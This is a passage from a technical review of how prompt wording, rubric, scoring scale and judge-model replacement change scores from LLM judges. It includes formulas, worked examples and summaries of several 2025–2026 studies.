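Subtracting the judge's disagreement with itself keeps random noise from counting as an effect of wording, but it has a side effect. Let $p_k$ be the probability that a judge gives answer $k$ to an item under one wording, and $q_k$ the probability under the other. Two independent calls with different wordings agree with probability $\sum_k p_k q_k$. Two calls with the same wording agree with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$ or $\sum_k q_k^2$. Subtracting the average of the last two from the first gives

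$$\sum_k p_kq_k-\tfrac12\Big(\sum_k p_k^2+\sum_k q_k^2\Big)=-\tfrac12\sum_k(p_k-q_k)^2$$

The result is negative whenever the two wordings lead to different probabilities. We therefore learn little from testing whether the effect is exactly zero, and its size matters more, as Bellibatlu and colleagues point out.

Moderate shifts look small because the formula squares them. Suppose a judge passes every reply with probability 0.5 under one wording and 0.6 under the other. The policy's value rises by 0.10, but the corrected loss of agreement is only 0.01. The flip rate would be 50 percent, which is a valid upper limit on the shift but far too loose to be useful. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same reply under a given wording, the corrected loss equals the flip rate and squaring no longer makes the shift look smaller.

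A test by Bellibatlu and colleagues showed how noise can hide a judge's sensitivity to wording. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the same items through an agent harness, the software that runs a model as an agent. The harness sent the items in batches of fifty and did not let the user set the temperature.

| Task | Access | Agreement on an identical prompt | Agreement across wordings | Loss from rewording |
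|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | direct | 99.8% | 79.2% | 20.6 points |
| Coherence | harness | 68.4% | 56.0% | 12.4 points |
| Factuality | direct | 100% | 95.6% | 4.4 points |
| Factuality | harness | 91.0% | 90.0% | 1.0 point |

Across all four tasks, the measured loss from rewording was 40 to 86 percent smaller in the harness, but the judge was also less stable there. Almost a third of its coherence ratings differed between runs with an identical prompt. The measured loss shrank because agreement between runs with the same wording fell further than agreement between runs with different wordings.

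The paired comparison covers one judge and one harness. Two later Claude models in the same harness also agreed with themselves much less often on coherence than on factuality, but the study had no direct results for those versions. A developer who plans to run a judge inside a harness should test it there and look at both agreement rates and the difference between them.

### Three smaller tests

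Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested two prompts on ten questions, with two OpenAI models as judges. For each question, each judge compared the same two responses 20 times under each prompt, and the most common verdict counted as the result. The result differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs, two for GPT-4o-mini and three for GPT-4.1-mini.

With so few cases, the 95 percent interval for that 25 percent runs from about 11 to 47 percent. Even that may be too narrow, because it treats the two judges' results on the same questions as independent. The responses were deliberately close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so changes were more likely than in a comparison with a clear winner.

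Chance may explain some of the five changes. In the main experiment, which used one prompt, at least 40 percent of verdicts differed from the most common one in 8 of the 58 combinations of judge and question. If a judge favours one response 60 percent of the time and never declares a tie, two separate sets of 20 votes will produce different winners about 30 percent of the time, even with the same prompt. Yagubyan did not report how often the result changed when the prompt stayed the same.

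The second prompt wasn't a pure paraphrase of the first, either. It dropped the first prompt's list of criteria (quality, helpfulness, correctness and completeness), asked which response better satisfied the request, and told the judge to think step by step. The study doesn't report the direction of the five changes, so the shift in either model's win rate is unknown.

A larger test with numerical scores has a similar gap. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built LLM Jury-on-Demand, a system that selects judges for each item from a pool of ten. To test its robustness, they had the judges rate the completeness of summaries from 1 to 5, then removed the list of valid scores from the prompt. On average, about 30 percent of the scores changed by one point.

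If all of those changes had gone in the same direction, the average score would have moved by 0.3 points, or 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1. If 20 percent of scores had risen and 10 percent had fallen, the average would have moved by 0.1 points. Li and colleagues don't report the mean change. They also don't compare the changes with those from repeating the original prompt, so some of them may be noise.

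They nevertheless describe their system as highly robust, partly because rewording the prompt seldom changed whether a score agreed with the human rating. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the scores for 439 of 495 items either matched the human score under both prompts or missed it under both. This consistency is useful for a system that predicts when judges are right, but it is less reassuring for a policy value, because a score that moves from one wrong number to another still changes the average.

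Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, made smaller edits to the prompts of seven judges. One version had typos in five prominent words, another had three extra line breaks, and a third had synonyms for five verbs or adjectives. Item response theory comes from educational testing and estimates the quality behind a set of ratings. In the study's model, the probability that response $j$ gets a rating of at least $k$ under prompt version $p$ is

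$$P(Y_{pj}\ge k)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\alpha_p(\theta_j-\beta_{pk})\big)}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the response's estimated quality, which is the same for every version of the prompt. The value $\alpha_p$ describes how sharply the judge separates good responses from bad ones, and $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality above which a rating of at least $k$ is more likely than not.

For each version, Choi and colleagues measured how much quality varied among responses with the same rating. They divided the standard deviation of this figure across versions by its mean, and treated a result below 0.10 as consistent. Most results for text tasks were below 0.30, while those for images ranged from 0.16 to 1.32. Results also differed widely between judges, with 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for GPT-4o-mini on the fluency of summaries.

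The paper's results are mixed on whether larger models were more consistent on text, although it concludes that they were. The larger of two Qwen3 models did worse than the smaller one on three of the five criteria in HelpSteer-2, a dataset of rated responses.

This measure can't detect a shift in the mean. Suppose the original ratings were all 2 or higher, and a typo made the judge lower each one by a point. Responses that shared a rating before would still share one, so the judge would still score as perfectly consistent, even though the average had dropped by a full point. The study therefore shows that trivial edits can change how a judge groups responses, but it doesn't show how much they change a policy's estimated value.

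### Prompts that different researchers would write

Paraphrases written by a model may differ less than prompts that researchers write independently. The model usually keeps the original prompt's criteria, their order and the amount of detail, whereas researchers choose these based on the quality they want to measure. A model may also reuse phrases it produces often, and a check for equivalent meaning removes the paraphrases that differ most from the original.

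Suppose many researchers each write a prompt, and a model then paraphrases every one of them. The variance due to wording has two parts:

$$\tau_{\text{wording}}^2=\tau_{\text{between researchers}}^2+\tau_{\text{within paraphrases}}^2$$

A study that paraphrases a single prompt estimates only the variation among paraphrases and misses the variation between researchers. If the standard deviation is 0.03 between researchers and 0.01 among paraphrases of one prompt, the total is about 0.032, and the study's estimate would be less than a third of that. Generating more paraphrases of the same prompt would not correct this underestimate.

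Choi and colleagues' edits are a clear example of this narrow range. They replaced only five words in each prompt, using synonyms supplied by GPT-4o-mini. They treat a full paraphrase as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test, because earlier research found that such changes can alter a model's output substantially. The wordings in *JudgeSense* are full sentences, but they are also similar to one another. All five coherence prompts use the word "coherence" or "coherent", define 1 as incoherent and 5 as very coherent, and ask only for a number.

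There is little direct evidence on the size of the difference. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe a study by Arabzadeh and Clarke that compared 90 prompts, some written by people and some by models, for judging the relevance of search results. It measured the judges' accuracy against human labels, which doesn't show how far the average score would move. Yagubyan's two prompts differ more than the pairs in *JudgeSense* and changed a larger share of results. But the responses being judged were also closer in quality, so the larger share could be due to either difference.

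Prompts from different researchers would differ in their criteria as well as their wording. If only one of two prompts mentions brevity, a judge that follows both correctly should give different scores. Some of the additional variance would therefore come from differences in the rubric.

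## How much do the rubric and the scoring scale matter?

A new rubric or scale can change a policy's estimated value even if the judge's assessment of every reply stays the same, because it changes how the judge turns an assessment into a number. In the main experiment described below, changing only the scale or the level of detail in the prompt typically moved the average by one to three percent of the scale's range. One unsuitable scale moved it by as much as 15 percent.

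### From an assessment to a score

A scale with $K$ levels divides the range of quality at $K-1$ cut points. If we convert the scores 1 to $K$ to a range from 0 to 1, the policy's value is

$$V=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=2}^{K}P(q\ge c_k)$$

where $q$ is the judge's assessment of a reply's quality and $c_k$ is the lowest quality that earns a score of $k$. The cut points play the same role as the $\beta$ values in Choi and colleagues' model.

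Changing the anchors, the descriptions attached to the scores, moves the cut points. Suppose the shop changes the meaning of a 5 from "problem solved" to "problem solved, with nothing to improve", and 40 percent of B's replies and 10 percent of A's drop from 5 to 4. B's value falls by 0.4/4 = 0.10 and A's by 0.1/4 = 0.025, so B's lead shrinks by 0.075.

Converting scores to a common range doesn't undo such shifts, because the conversion uses only the ends of the scale. If a judge gives the same replies 7 out of 10 on one scale and 4 out of 5 on another, the converted scores are 0.70 and 0.80.

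A scale centred on zero adds another problem, because people often use zero to mean "neutral" or "none". On a toxicity scale from −3 to 3, a harmless sentence should get −3. If the judge gives it 0, the score becomes 4 instead of 1 after conversion to a 1–7 scale. If this happens to one sentence in ten, the average rises by 0.3 points.

Detailed criteria tend to lower scores because each extra condition gives the judge another reason to mark a reply down. The stricter rubric may also no longer measure the same target.

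### 120 designs for each rating task

Laurène Vaugrante and Thilo Hagendorff measured these effects in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, using ten reasoning models as judges. Each model rated sentences with every combination of three prompts and four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100), for a total of 120 designs across the ten models. The minimal prompt gave only the task and the scale. The short prompt added instructions and three examples, and the long prompt also described every score and listed principles and steps to follow.

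The judges rated the sentiment of 501 sentences and the toxicity of 521. People had rated the same sentences from 1 to 7, with ten raters per sentence for sentiment and 15 for toxicity. Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted all the judges' scores to that range and compared each design's average with the human average. This comparison directly measures the error in an estimated average, which a flip rate does not.

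The errors were mostly small. Across both tasks, a design's average differed from the human average by 0.11 points, less than 2 percent of the range, and only 7 percent of designs were off by more than 0.3. On toxicity, the typical error was 0.16 points. Two widely used toxicity classifiers, Detoxify and Perspective API, gave averages 1.03 and 0.82 points too low.

Ratings of single sentences were less accurate, typically off by 0.49 points, but errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out in the averages.

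The next table shows how many points the average moved on the 1–7 scale when Vaugrante and Hagendorff changed one choice and kept the others fixed.

| Choice changed | Sentiment: typical (largest) shift | Toxicity: typical (largest) shift | Toxicity without the −3 to 3 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.06 (0.24) | 0.19 (0.93) | 0.07 (0.29) |
| Prompt detail | 0.05 (0.26) | 0.15 (0.71) | 0.13 (0.44) |
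| Judge model | 0.08 (0.39) | 0.15 (0.53) | 0.15 (0.53) |

The largest shift from changing only the scoring scale was 0.93 points, or 0.155 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is larger than the true difference of 0.12 between the shop's two policies.

The centred scale caused most of the scale effect. With it, judges overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average, while the typical error on the other scales was 0.10 to 0.13. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the judges read zero as "neutral". They didn't test this explanation separately, but two of their results fit it. The error shrank with longer prompts, which made the meaning of the scores clearer, and it didn't appear for sentiment, where the middle of the scale does mean neutral.

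According to the study, the judge model is the main source of variance. The scale had a larger typical effect than the model on toxicity, but only because of the centred version. Without that version, the model mattered most on both tasks. Each model also tended to rate either too high or too low on both tasks.

However, no model was consistently the best judge. For toxicity, GLM-5.3 agreed most closely with people in four of the twelve combinations of prompt and scale, but ranked ninth in two others. Averaging three designs with different models reduced the error by 35 to 37 percent. Averaging three scales with the same model and prompt reduced the toxicity error by only 4.6 percent once the centred scale was excluded.

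These results also roughly indicate the specification variance $\tau^2$. Two designs picked at random gave averages that differed by 0.09 points for sentiment and 0.22 for toxicity. If the effects of the designs are roughly normal, the expected difference between two of them is $2\tau/\sqrt{\pi}$, which makes $\tau$ about 0.013 for sentiment and 0.033 for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. The toxicity figure is close to the 0.03 in the earlier coverage example. However, a single model wrote all the sentences to cover a range of sentiment or toxicity, so $\tau$ could differ for a real policy's replies.

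### Is there a best scale?

The two finer scales, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, had a typical error of 0.08 points in the average, against 0.15 for the two coarser ones. Most of this gap again comes from the centred scale's larger error, since the 1–7 scale had a typical error of 0.10. The finer scales also did better on single sentences. This may be partly because the human averages were fractions, which a judge limited to whole numbers can't match.

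Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached a different result in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*. Six judges scored the same items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The judges could give fractional scores on every scale, so only the range changed.

The study converted all scores to a range from 0 to 1 and measured agreement between scales with the intraclass correlation. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls when one set of scores is consistently higher than another. Agreement was high for toxicity, moral choices and sentence similarity. It was much lower for the quality of summaries and of answers to MT-Bench questions, especially with weaker judges. The judges ran at temperature 1, so some of the disagreement may be due to chance.

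Twelve graduate students also rated 150 of the items on all three scales. Their average ratings agreed best with the judges' averages on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues note that the best scale depended on the benchmark.

The two studies aren't directly comparable, because the tasks were mostly different and the students used the same scale as the judges, whereas Vaugrante and Hagendorff's raters always used 1 to 7. Neither study therefore establishes a best scale for all purposes, but both suggest that the choice of scale matters more when the task is more subjective.

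### Equal accuracy, different policy values

In their other experiment, Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked judges whether answers were correct. The judges saw Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, each next to the official answer. Ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort gave 60 designs.

Accuracy averaged 96.5 percent and ranged from 92.7 to 98.3 percent. All 60 designs gave the same verdict on 429 answers. Reasoning effort made almost no difference to accuracy or the balance of errors.

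The prompts changed leniency, which the study defines as the share of a judge's errors that are false positives, meaning wrong answers marked as correct. Leniency was 81.3 percent with the minimal prompt, 73.3 percent with the short one and 52.4 percent with the long one, while accuracy stayed between 96.0 and 96.8 percent. The choice of model affected leniency more, with a gap of 56.1 percentage points between the most and least lenient models.

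A judge can become less lenient by rejecting more correct answers, even if it accepts just as many wrong ones. Leniency fell with the long prompt mostly because wrong rejections tripled. The published percentages, based on 12,000 verdicts per prompt, imply that wrong rejections rose from about 76 with the minimal prompt to about 226 with the long one, while wrong acceptances fell from about 330 to about 249.

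To see the effect on a policy's value, let $a$ be the judge's accuracy and $L$ its leniency. False positives make up a share $(1-a)L$ of all verdicts and raise the estimate. False negatives make up $(1-a)(1-L)$ and lower it. Therefore

$$\text{estimated share correct}-\text{true share correct}=(1-a)(2L-1)$$

The minimal prompt makes the estimate about 2.1 points too high, and the long prompt about 0.2 points. The 29-point fall in leniency lowers the policy's estimated value by only about 1.9 points because there are few errors.

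For single judges the shift can be larger. The counts below come from the study's percentages, with 1,200 verdicts in each row.

| Judge and prompt | Accuracy | Leniency | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections | Error in the policy's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, minimal | 93.7% | 97.4% | 74 | 2 | +6.0 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, long | 93.5% | 28.2% | 22 | 56 | −2.8 points |
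| DeepSeek V4 Pro, minimal | 98.1% | 82.6% | 19 | 4 | +1.3 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, long | 93.7% | 28.9% | 22 | 54 | −2.7 points |

Gemini 3.7 Flash with the minimal prompt and GPT-5.6 Terra with the long one are almost equally accurate, but their estimates for the same answers differ by 8.8 points. If 70 percent of the answers were correct, the estimate would be 76.0 percent with one judge and 67.2 percent with the other. Part of this gap may be because Gemini was judging another Gemini model's answers, as Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect. The two DeepSeek rows differ only in the prompt, and changing it moved the estimate by 3.9 points.

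The accuracy figures call for some caution because most of the reference labels came from the judges themselves. When at least 90 percent of designs gave an answer the same verdict, that verdict became the reference label, which settled 553 of the 600 labels. A mistake shared by nearly all the judges would therefore count as correct. On the other 47 answers, which the researchers labeled by hand, average accuracy was 64.4 percent.

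The long prompt also required judges to reject an answer with a critical error in its reasoning, even if the final result looked plausible. Some of the rejections counted as "wrong" may therefore be correct under this stricter rule. But the 8.8-point gap is the difference between the shares of answers that the two judges accepted, so it doesn't depend on the reference labels.

### Order, labels and reference answers

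Some features of a rubric shouldn't affect the score, such as the order in which it describes the levels. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, began studying these features after adding one example of a response worth 4 points changed how a judge for a financial advice assistant scored unrelated responses.

Five judges scored about 5,400 responses from 1 to 5 at temperature 0. They then scored them again with the descriptions of the scores reordered, the digits replaced with letters or Roman numerals, or a reference answer worth 5 points added. The table shows results on BiGGen Bench, a benchmark of 2,780 responses, for the strongest and weakest of the three judges that the paper highlights.

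| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o: scores changed | GPT-4o: mean absolute change | Qwen3-8B: scores changed | Qwen3-8B: mean absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions run from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 0.29 | 46.2% | 0.53 |
| Descriptions in random order | 22.6% | 0.27 | 34.9% | 0.40 |
| Letters E to A | 18.2% | 0.21 | 30.5% | 0.35 |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 0.19 | 33.0% | 0.38 |
| Added reference answer worth 5 | 45.5% | 0.56 | 36.5% | 0.44 |

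Like the flip rate for yes-or-no verdicts, the mean absolute change is only an upper limit on the shift in the average. For the descending order, that limit is 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Qwen3-8B on a scale from 0 to 1. The actual shifts from order and labels were probably smaller, because the distribution of scores changed little for every judge except Qwen3-8B. Some of the changes may be noise, since the study doesn't compare them with repeated runs of the original prompt.

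Reference answers had a larger effect on the distribution of scores. When the reference answer was worth 1 to 4 points, several judges gave many responses a similar score. The judges' scores had among their highest correlations with human ratings when the reference answer was worth 5 points. A reference answer also tells the judge more about what a good response looks like, so not every change in the scores is an error.

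Li, Dou and colleagues recommend trying unusual formats, such as descending order or letter grades, but the evidence for this is weak. On BiGGen Bench, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.567 to 0.584 with descending order and to 0.595 with random order, which they advise against.

### Removing the detailed criteria

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on plans for using software tools. A judge gave each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 for its choice of tools, their parameters, their order and how much of the request it covered. A program scored the same plans by comparing each with a known correct plan. Alignment was 100 percent if the judge's scores matched the program's exactly, and it fell as the scores moved further apart.

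The usual prompt defined the four criteria and their score levels. When a short free-form instruction replaced it, alignment fell by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points for Qwen3-32B judging plans by Llama 3.3 70B. For QwQ-32B judging plans by the much smaller SmolLM3-3B, alignment fell by 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones, but rose by 0.8 on hard ones. Detailed criteria don't always bring a judge closer to the reference.

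The two prompts differed in more than their amount of detail. The short one is a brief paragraph that names the criteria without defining them, although the paper calls it a one-sentence instruction. It also allowed any number between 0 and 1, so the scale changed too. The detailed prompt described rules close to the program's own, such as ignoring parameter values, which made agreement with the program easier.

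A smaller change affected some policies much more than others. The detailed prompt told judges to give full marks unless they saw a clear violation. Verma and colleagues lowered this default score from 1 to 0.5 and tested the change on hard requests, without showing judges the correct plan. Alignment rose by 0.4 to 1.0 points for plans by the three strongest models, but by 4.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.6 points for SmolLM3-3B.

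Verma and colleagues conclude that the generous default gave weak models too much credit. If so, it also made the gap between strong and weak models look smaller than it was, which is a policy-by-specification interaction.

Partial credit was another source of disagreement. Judges gave a score of 0.5 in 12 to 28 percent of their verdicts, depending on the model. In the two pairs of judges that the paper examined closely, about 95 percent or more of the disagreements involved a 0.5.

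### Scoring one reply or comparing two

Asking a judge which of two responses is better avoids the need for cut points. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested separate scoring and direct comparison on 403 pairs of responses, where one response used a user's history appropriately and the other contained a known error. When five judges scored each response separately from 1 to 5, the better one got the higher score in 63.0 percent of pairs, and the two tied in 35.9 percent. When the judges compared the responses directly, they chose the better one 89.0 percent of the time.

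Scoring lost information mainly through ties, since it ranked the worse response higher in only about 1 percent of pairs. Breaking the ties at random would have given about 81 percent accuracy, roughly 8 points below direct comparison.

*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found a different reason for the advantage of comparisons. Judges that compared papers matched human scores better than judges that rated each paper separately, but the advantage disappeared after recalibration. The two methods ordered the papers about equally well but placed their scores at different points on the scale.

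*Ask Which, Not How Good* found that switching to comparisons nearly removed the policy-by-specification interaction, and that a better scoring prompt also helped. When MT-Bench's own template replaced a generic rubric, the maximum reliability rose from 0.623 to 0.798, no matter how many items were used.

Comparisons, however, are sensitive to the order of the responses. In the same study, an evaluation that didn't balance the order had a bias 1.23 times as large as the median effect it was meant to detect. According to the paper, this bias outweighs the entire gain in reliability from adding judges.

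Comparisons can also exaggerate small differences. In Yagubyan's experiment, the average scores of the two sets of responses differed by 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, and neither difference was statistically significant. When the same judges compared the responses, they still picked winners, and often changed their choice when asked again.

A win rate also measures something different from an average score, even with a perfectly consistent judge. Suppose B's reply is 0.1 points better than A's on 90 percent of requests and 2 points worse on the other 10 percent. B wins 90 percent of the comparisons, but its average score is 0.11 points lower than A's.

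## What happens when the judge model is replaced?

Replacing the judge model changes the judge specification even if the instruction, rubric and scale stay the same. In an essay-scoring audit described below, one new model version lowered the average score by 13 percent of the scale, and another raised it by almost as much. Some replacements also change how responses rank, which adjusting the average can't correct.

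### How a replacement happens

A team may choose to upgrade to a newer judge. The provider may also point an alias to a new model, or withdraw a snapshot so that the team has to find another judge.

Using a snapshot prevents the provider from switching the judge model without notice, but the provider can still withdraw the snapshot. OpenAI classes each of its models as active (no announced shutdown date), deprecated (works until a stated shutdown date) or shut down (no longer accepts requests). *Deprecation notice*, a forum post that reproduces an email from OpenAI, lists dated snapshots with a shutdown date of 23 July 2026, including a GPT-4o search model from March 2025. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page also includes model names that end in "latest", so aliases can be withdrawn too.

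*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) has no English results for one of its judges, Claude Sonnet 4, because the provider restricted access to the model after it had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score the English ones.

Even a snapshot may behave differently over time, because the provider can change the software that runs it. To be sure that the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) stay the same, an evaluator has to keep a copy of an open-weight model.

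### Three ways the scores can change

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a judge's score as the result of three steps. The judge assesses a response on several criteria, combines the assessments into one number, and converts that number into a score. For version $v$ of the judge,

$$J_v(x,y)=g_v\big(w_v^\top z(x,y)+b_v\big)$$

Here $z$ is the list of assessments, $w_v$ contains the weight of each criterion, $b_v$ is an offset, and $g_v$ is an increasing function that produces the score. A new version can change the offset, the weights or the function.

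Suppose the shop's judge assesses correctness and completeness. The old version weights them 0.7 and 0.3, with no offset. The table shows three replies and three possible new versions of the judge.

| Reply | Correctness | Completeness | Old judge | Moved origin | Changed order | Lost resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 7 |
| Q | 6 | 7 | 6.3 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 7 |
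| R | 3 | 6 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 7 |
| Average | 5.67 | 5.67 | 5.67 | 6.67 | 5.67 | 7 |

With a moved origin, the new version adds 1 to every score. Subtracting 1 restores the old scores.

In the case where the order changes, the new version weights correctness 0.4 and completeness 0.6. P and Q swap places, although the average stays the same. No conversion of the old scores can predict the new ones. For example, replies with assessments of (6, 6) and (7.5, 2.5) both score 6.0 with the old judge, but 6.0 and 4.5 with the new one. Zhang and Yang prove that if the assessments vary enough, an increasing conversion exists only when the new weights are a positive multiple of the old ones.

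When the judge loses resolution, $g$ becomes almost flat. If the new version multiplies the old score by 0.05, adds 6.5 and rounds to a whole number, all three replies get a 7.

These changes affect a comparison of policies differently. Suppose all of policy A's replies resemble P and all of policy B's resemble Q. With the old judge, A leads by 0.5 points. If the new judge moves the origin, A keeps the same lead (approximately, if $g$ is curved), as long as the same version scores both policies. If the new judge changes the order, B leads by 1.0. If it loses resolution, the two policies tie.

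### Three replacements with frozen weights

Zhang and Yang replaced three open-weight judge models with later versions from the same families. Replacing Qwen 3.5 with 3.6 and Mistral-Small 3.1 with 3.2 kept the model size the same, while replacing Gemma 3 with Gemma 4 increased it from 27 to 31 billion parameters. Both versions of each judge scored research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions, using the same prompt and settings. Zhang and Yang fixed the plan for each stage before collecting its scores.

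Zhang and Yang used 48 proposals as probe items, which they call anchors. Probe items are a fixed set that an evaluator scores again to check for changes in the judge. Twelve of the proposals were sound, 12 had known flaws and 24 were ordinary. Zhang and Yang also used a larger pool of other proposals, chosen without regard to flaws, with 220 for Qwen and Gemma and 300 for Mistral.

The table gives each shift in standard deviations of the scores, with 95 percent intervals in brackets. The fourth column shows how much of the top 30 percent of the pool changed with the new judge.

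| Replacement | Shift on probe items | Shift on the pool | Top 30% that changed | Tied pairs with the new judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient (0.15 to 0.49) | 0.33 more lenient (0.24 to 0.43) | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter (0.01 to 0.61) | 0.11 stricter (−0.03 to 0.26) | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient (0.34 to 0.96) | 0.45 more lenient (0.29 to 0.62) | 59% | 86% |

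Qwen's shift of 0.33 standard deviations is as large as the standard error from a sample of nine items. With 1,000 items, the usual 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.06 standard deviations to either side of the average, so the shift would be more than five times the margin of error.

Gemma's result is less certain. The shift on the probe items is no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests, and the interval for the pool includes zero. The average shift in the pool is small because large shifts in opposite directions mostly cancel out. When Zhang and Yang split the pool into thirds by human reviewers' scores, the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third, 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest. If one policy's responses resembled the weakest third and another's the strongest, the replacement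 would widen the gap between their scores by 1.23 standard deviations.

The new Mistral version gave 93 percent of the proposals in the pool the same score. It still wrote a specific explanation for each one, and when asked only to list defects, it distinguished flawed proposals from sound ones better than the old version did, but it no longer expressed this difference in its scores. Changing the temperature didn't fix this. Rewording the prompt raised the standard deviation of the scores from 0.31 to 0.53, compared with 0.94 for the old version with the original prompt, so the effect of replacing the judge model can depend on the prompt's wording.

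The effect of replacing the judge can also depend on the task. When the same two Mistral versions reviewed 48 pieces of code, the new one was 0.79 standard deviations more lenient but used the scale normally. The two Qwen versions differed clearly on proposals but showed no detectable shift on code.

Part of the turnover is chance, because scoring the pool twice with the same version also changed the top 30 percent. For the two Qwen versions, 24 and 29 percent of the top 30 percent changed between runs, so the replacement itself accounts for about 12 points of the turnover. For the old Mistral version, 38 percent changed. When 86 percent of pairs tie, the rule for breaking ties largely determines which proposals reach the top 30 percent. The turnover from the three replacements is 37 to 59 percent in the paper's main results but 34 to 52 percent in its appendix, and the paper doesn't explain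 the difference.

Zhang and Yang wanted to test the common belief that newer judges are stricter. The Qwen and Mistral results show that this isn't always true, but three replacements are too few to show whether newer judges are usually stricter or more lenient. The new Qwen and Gemma versions separated sound proposals from flawed ones more clearly than the old versions did, so a team could have good reason to adopt them and still be unable to compare new scores with old ones.

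### Does the new judge simply know more?

Two versions might disagree because one knows more about the subject. If so, giving both the same facts should bring their scores closer together. Zhang and Yang had a third model extract facts from each proposal and added the same list to both versions' prompts. As a control, they also tried lists of general facts about the research area that contained no information about the proposal.

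| Text added to the prompt | Gap between Qwen versions | Gap between Gemma versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 SD | 0.26 SD |
| Facts about the proposal | 0.24 SD | 0.23 SD |
| General facts about the area | 0.15 SD | 0.15 SD |

Across 128 proposals, the relevant facts closed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.16. The general facts closed it slightly more, but the difference wasn't significant. Zhang and Yang conclude that the small improvement came from having a list of facts rather than from its content.

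The test doesn't rule out every difference in knowledge. The facts were deliberately non-evaluative and covered only about 5 percent of the flaws that human reviewers had found. Lists of defects, which covered 29 percent, gave an inconclusive result for Qwen and Gemma and no improvement for Mistral. Zhang and Yang did not test evidence written by experts.

Another result complicates their three-step model, which assumes that both versions assess each criterion the same way and differ only in how they turn the assessments into a score. A separate language model compared the old and new versions' explanations. Among proposals whose score had changed by at least a point, the two explanations had the same substance in 46 percent of cases for Qwen, but only 19 percent for Gemma and 16 percent for Mistral. So the new version had often found different defects. No person checked these comparisons.

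### Accuracy can hide a change

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested whether replacing a judge with a larger or newer model makes its judgments more accurate. They compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model on four datasets with known labels. The judge picked the better of two responses on three datasets and graded single answers on the fourth.

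Accuracy improved reliably only between the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and only on two datasets. On LLMBar, which contains deliberately difficult comparisons, it rose from 46.3 to 61.7 percent. No MiniMax release differed significantly from the one before it, and the largest difference was 2.2 percentage points.

The MiniMax releases could still give different policy values, because equally accurate judges can differ in leniency, as Vaugrante and Hagendorff found. The study doesn't report how each replacement affected the win rates of the models that wrote the responses.

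The judges also differed in how often their verdicts depended on the order of the responses. Swapping the two responses changed 32.0 percent of verdicts on LLMBar for the smallest Qwen3 model and 11.7 to 14.7 percent for the MiniMax releases. A new judge, like a new wording, can therefore shift a win rate unless it judges each pair in both orders. Yang and colleagues use the term "evaluator-replacement ambiguity" for the general problem that a change in accuracy doesn't show what has changed in the judge.

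### What the essay audit means by "silent drift"

Sunkavalli measured changes in the average score directly. Twelve judges from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each judge scored every essay three times. Sunkavalli could compare an older model with a newer one in five cases.

The next table also shows two measures of agreement with the human scores, weighted kappa and correlation. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and it falls when one set of scores is consistently lower than the other. A constant difference between the two sets doesn't affect correlation.

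| Replacement | Change in average score | Change in weighted kappa (90% interval) | Correlation, old to new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 | 0.51 to 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
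| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 | 0.50 to 0.53 |

All five changes in the average were larger than chance would explain. On a scale from 0 to 1, they range from 0.019 to 0.133, and the two largest exceed the true difference of 0.12 between the shop's policies. Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much stricter with the next, so a team can't predict the direction of a change from the previous one.

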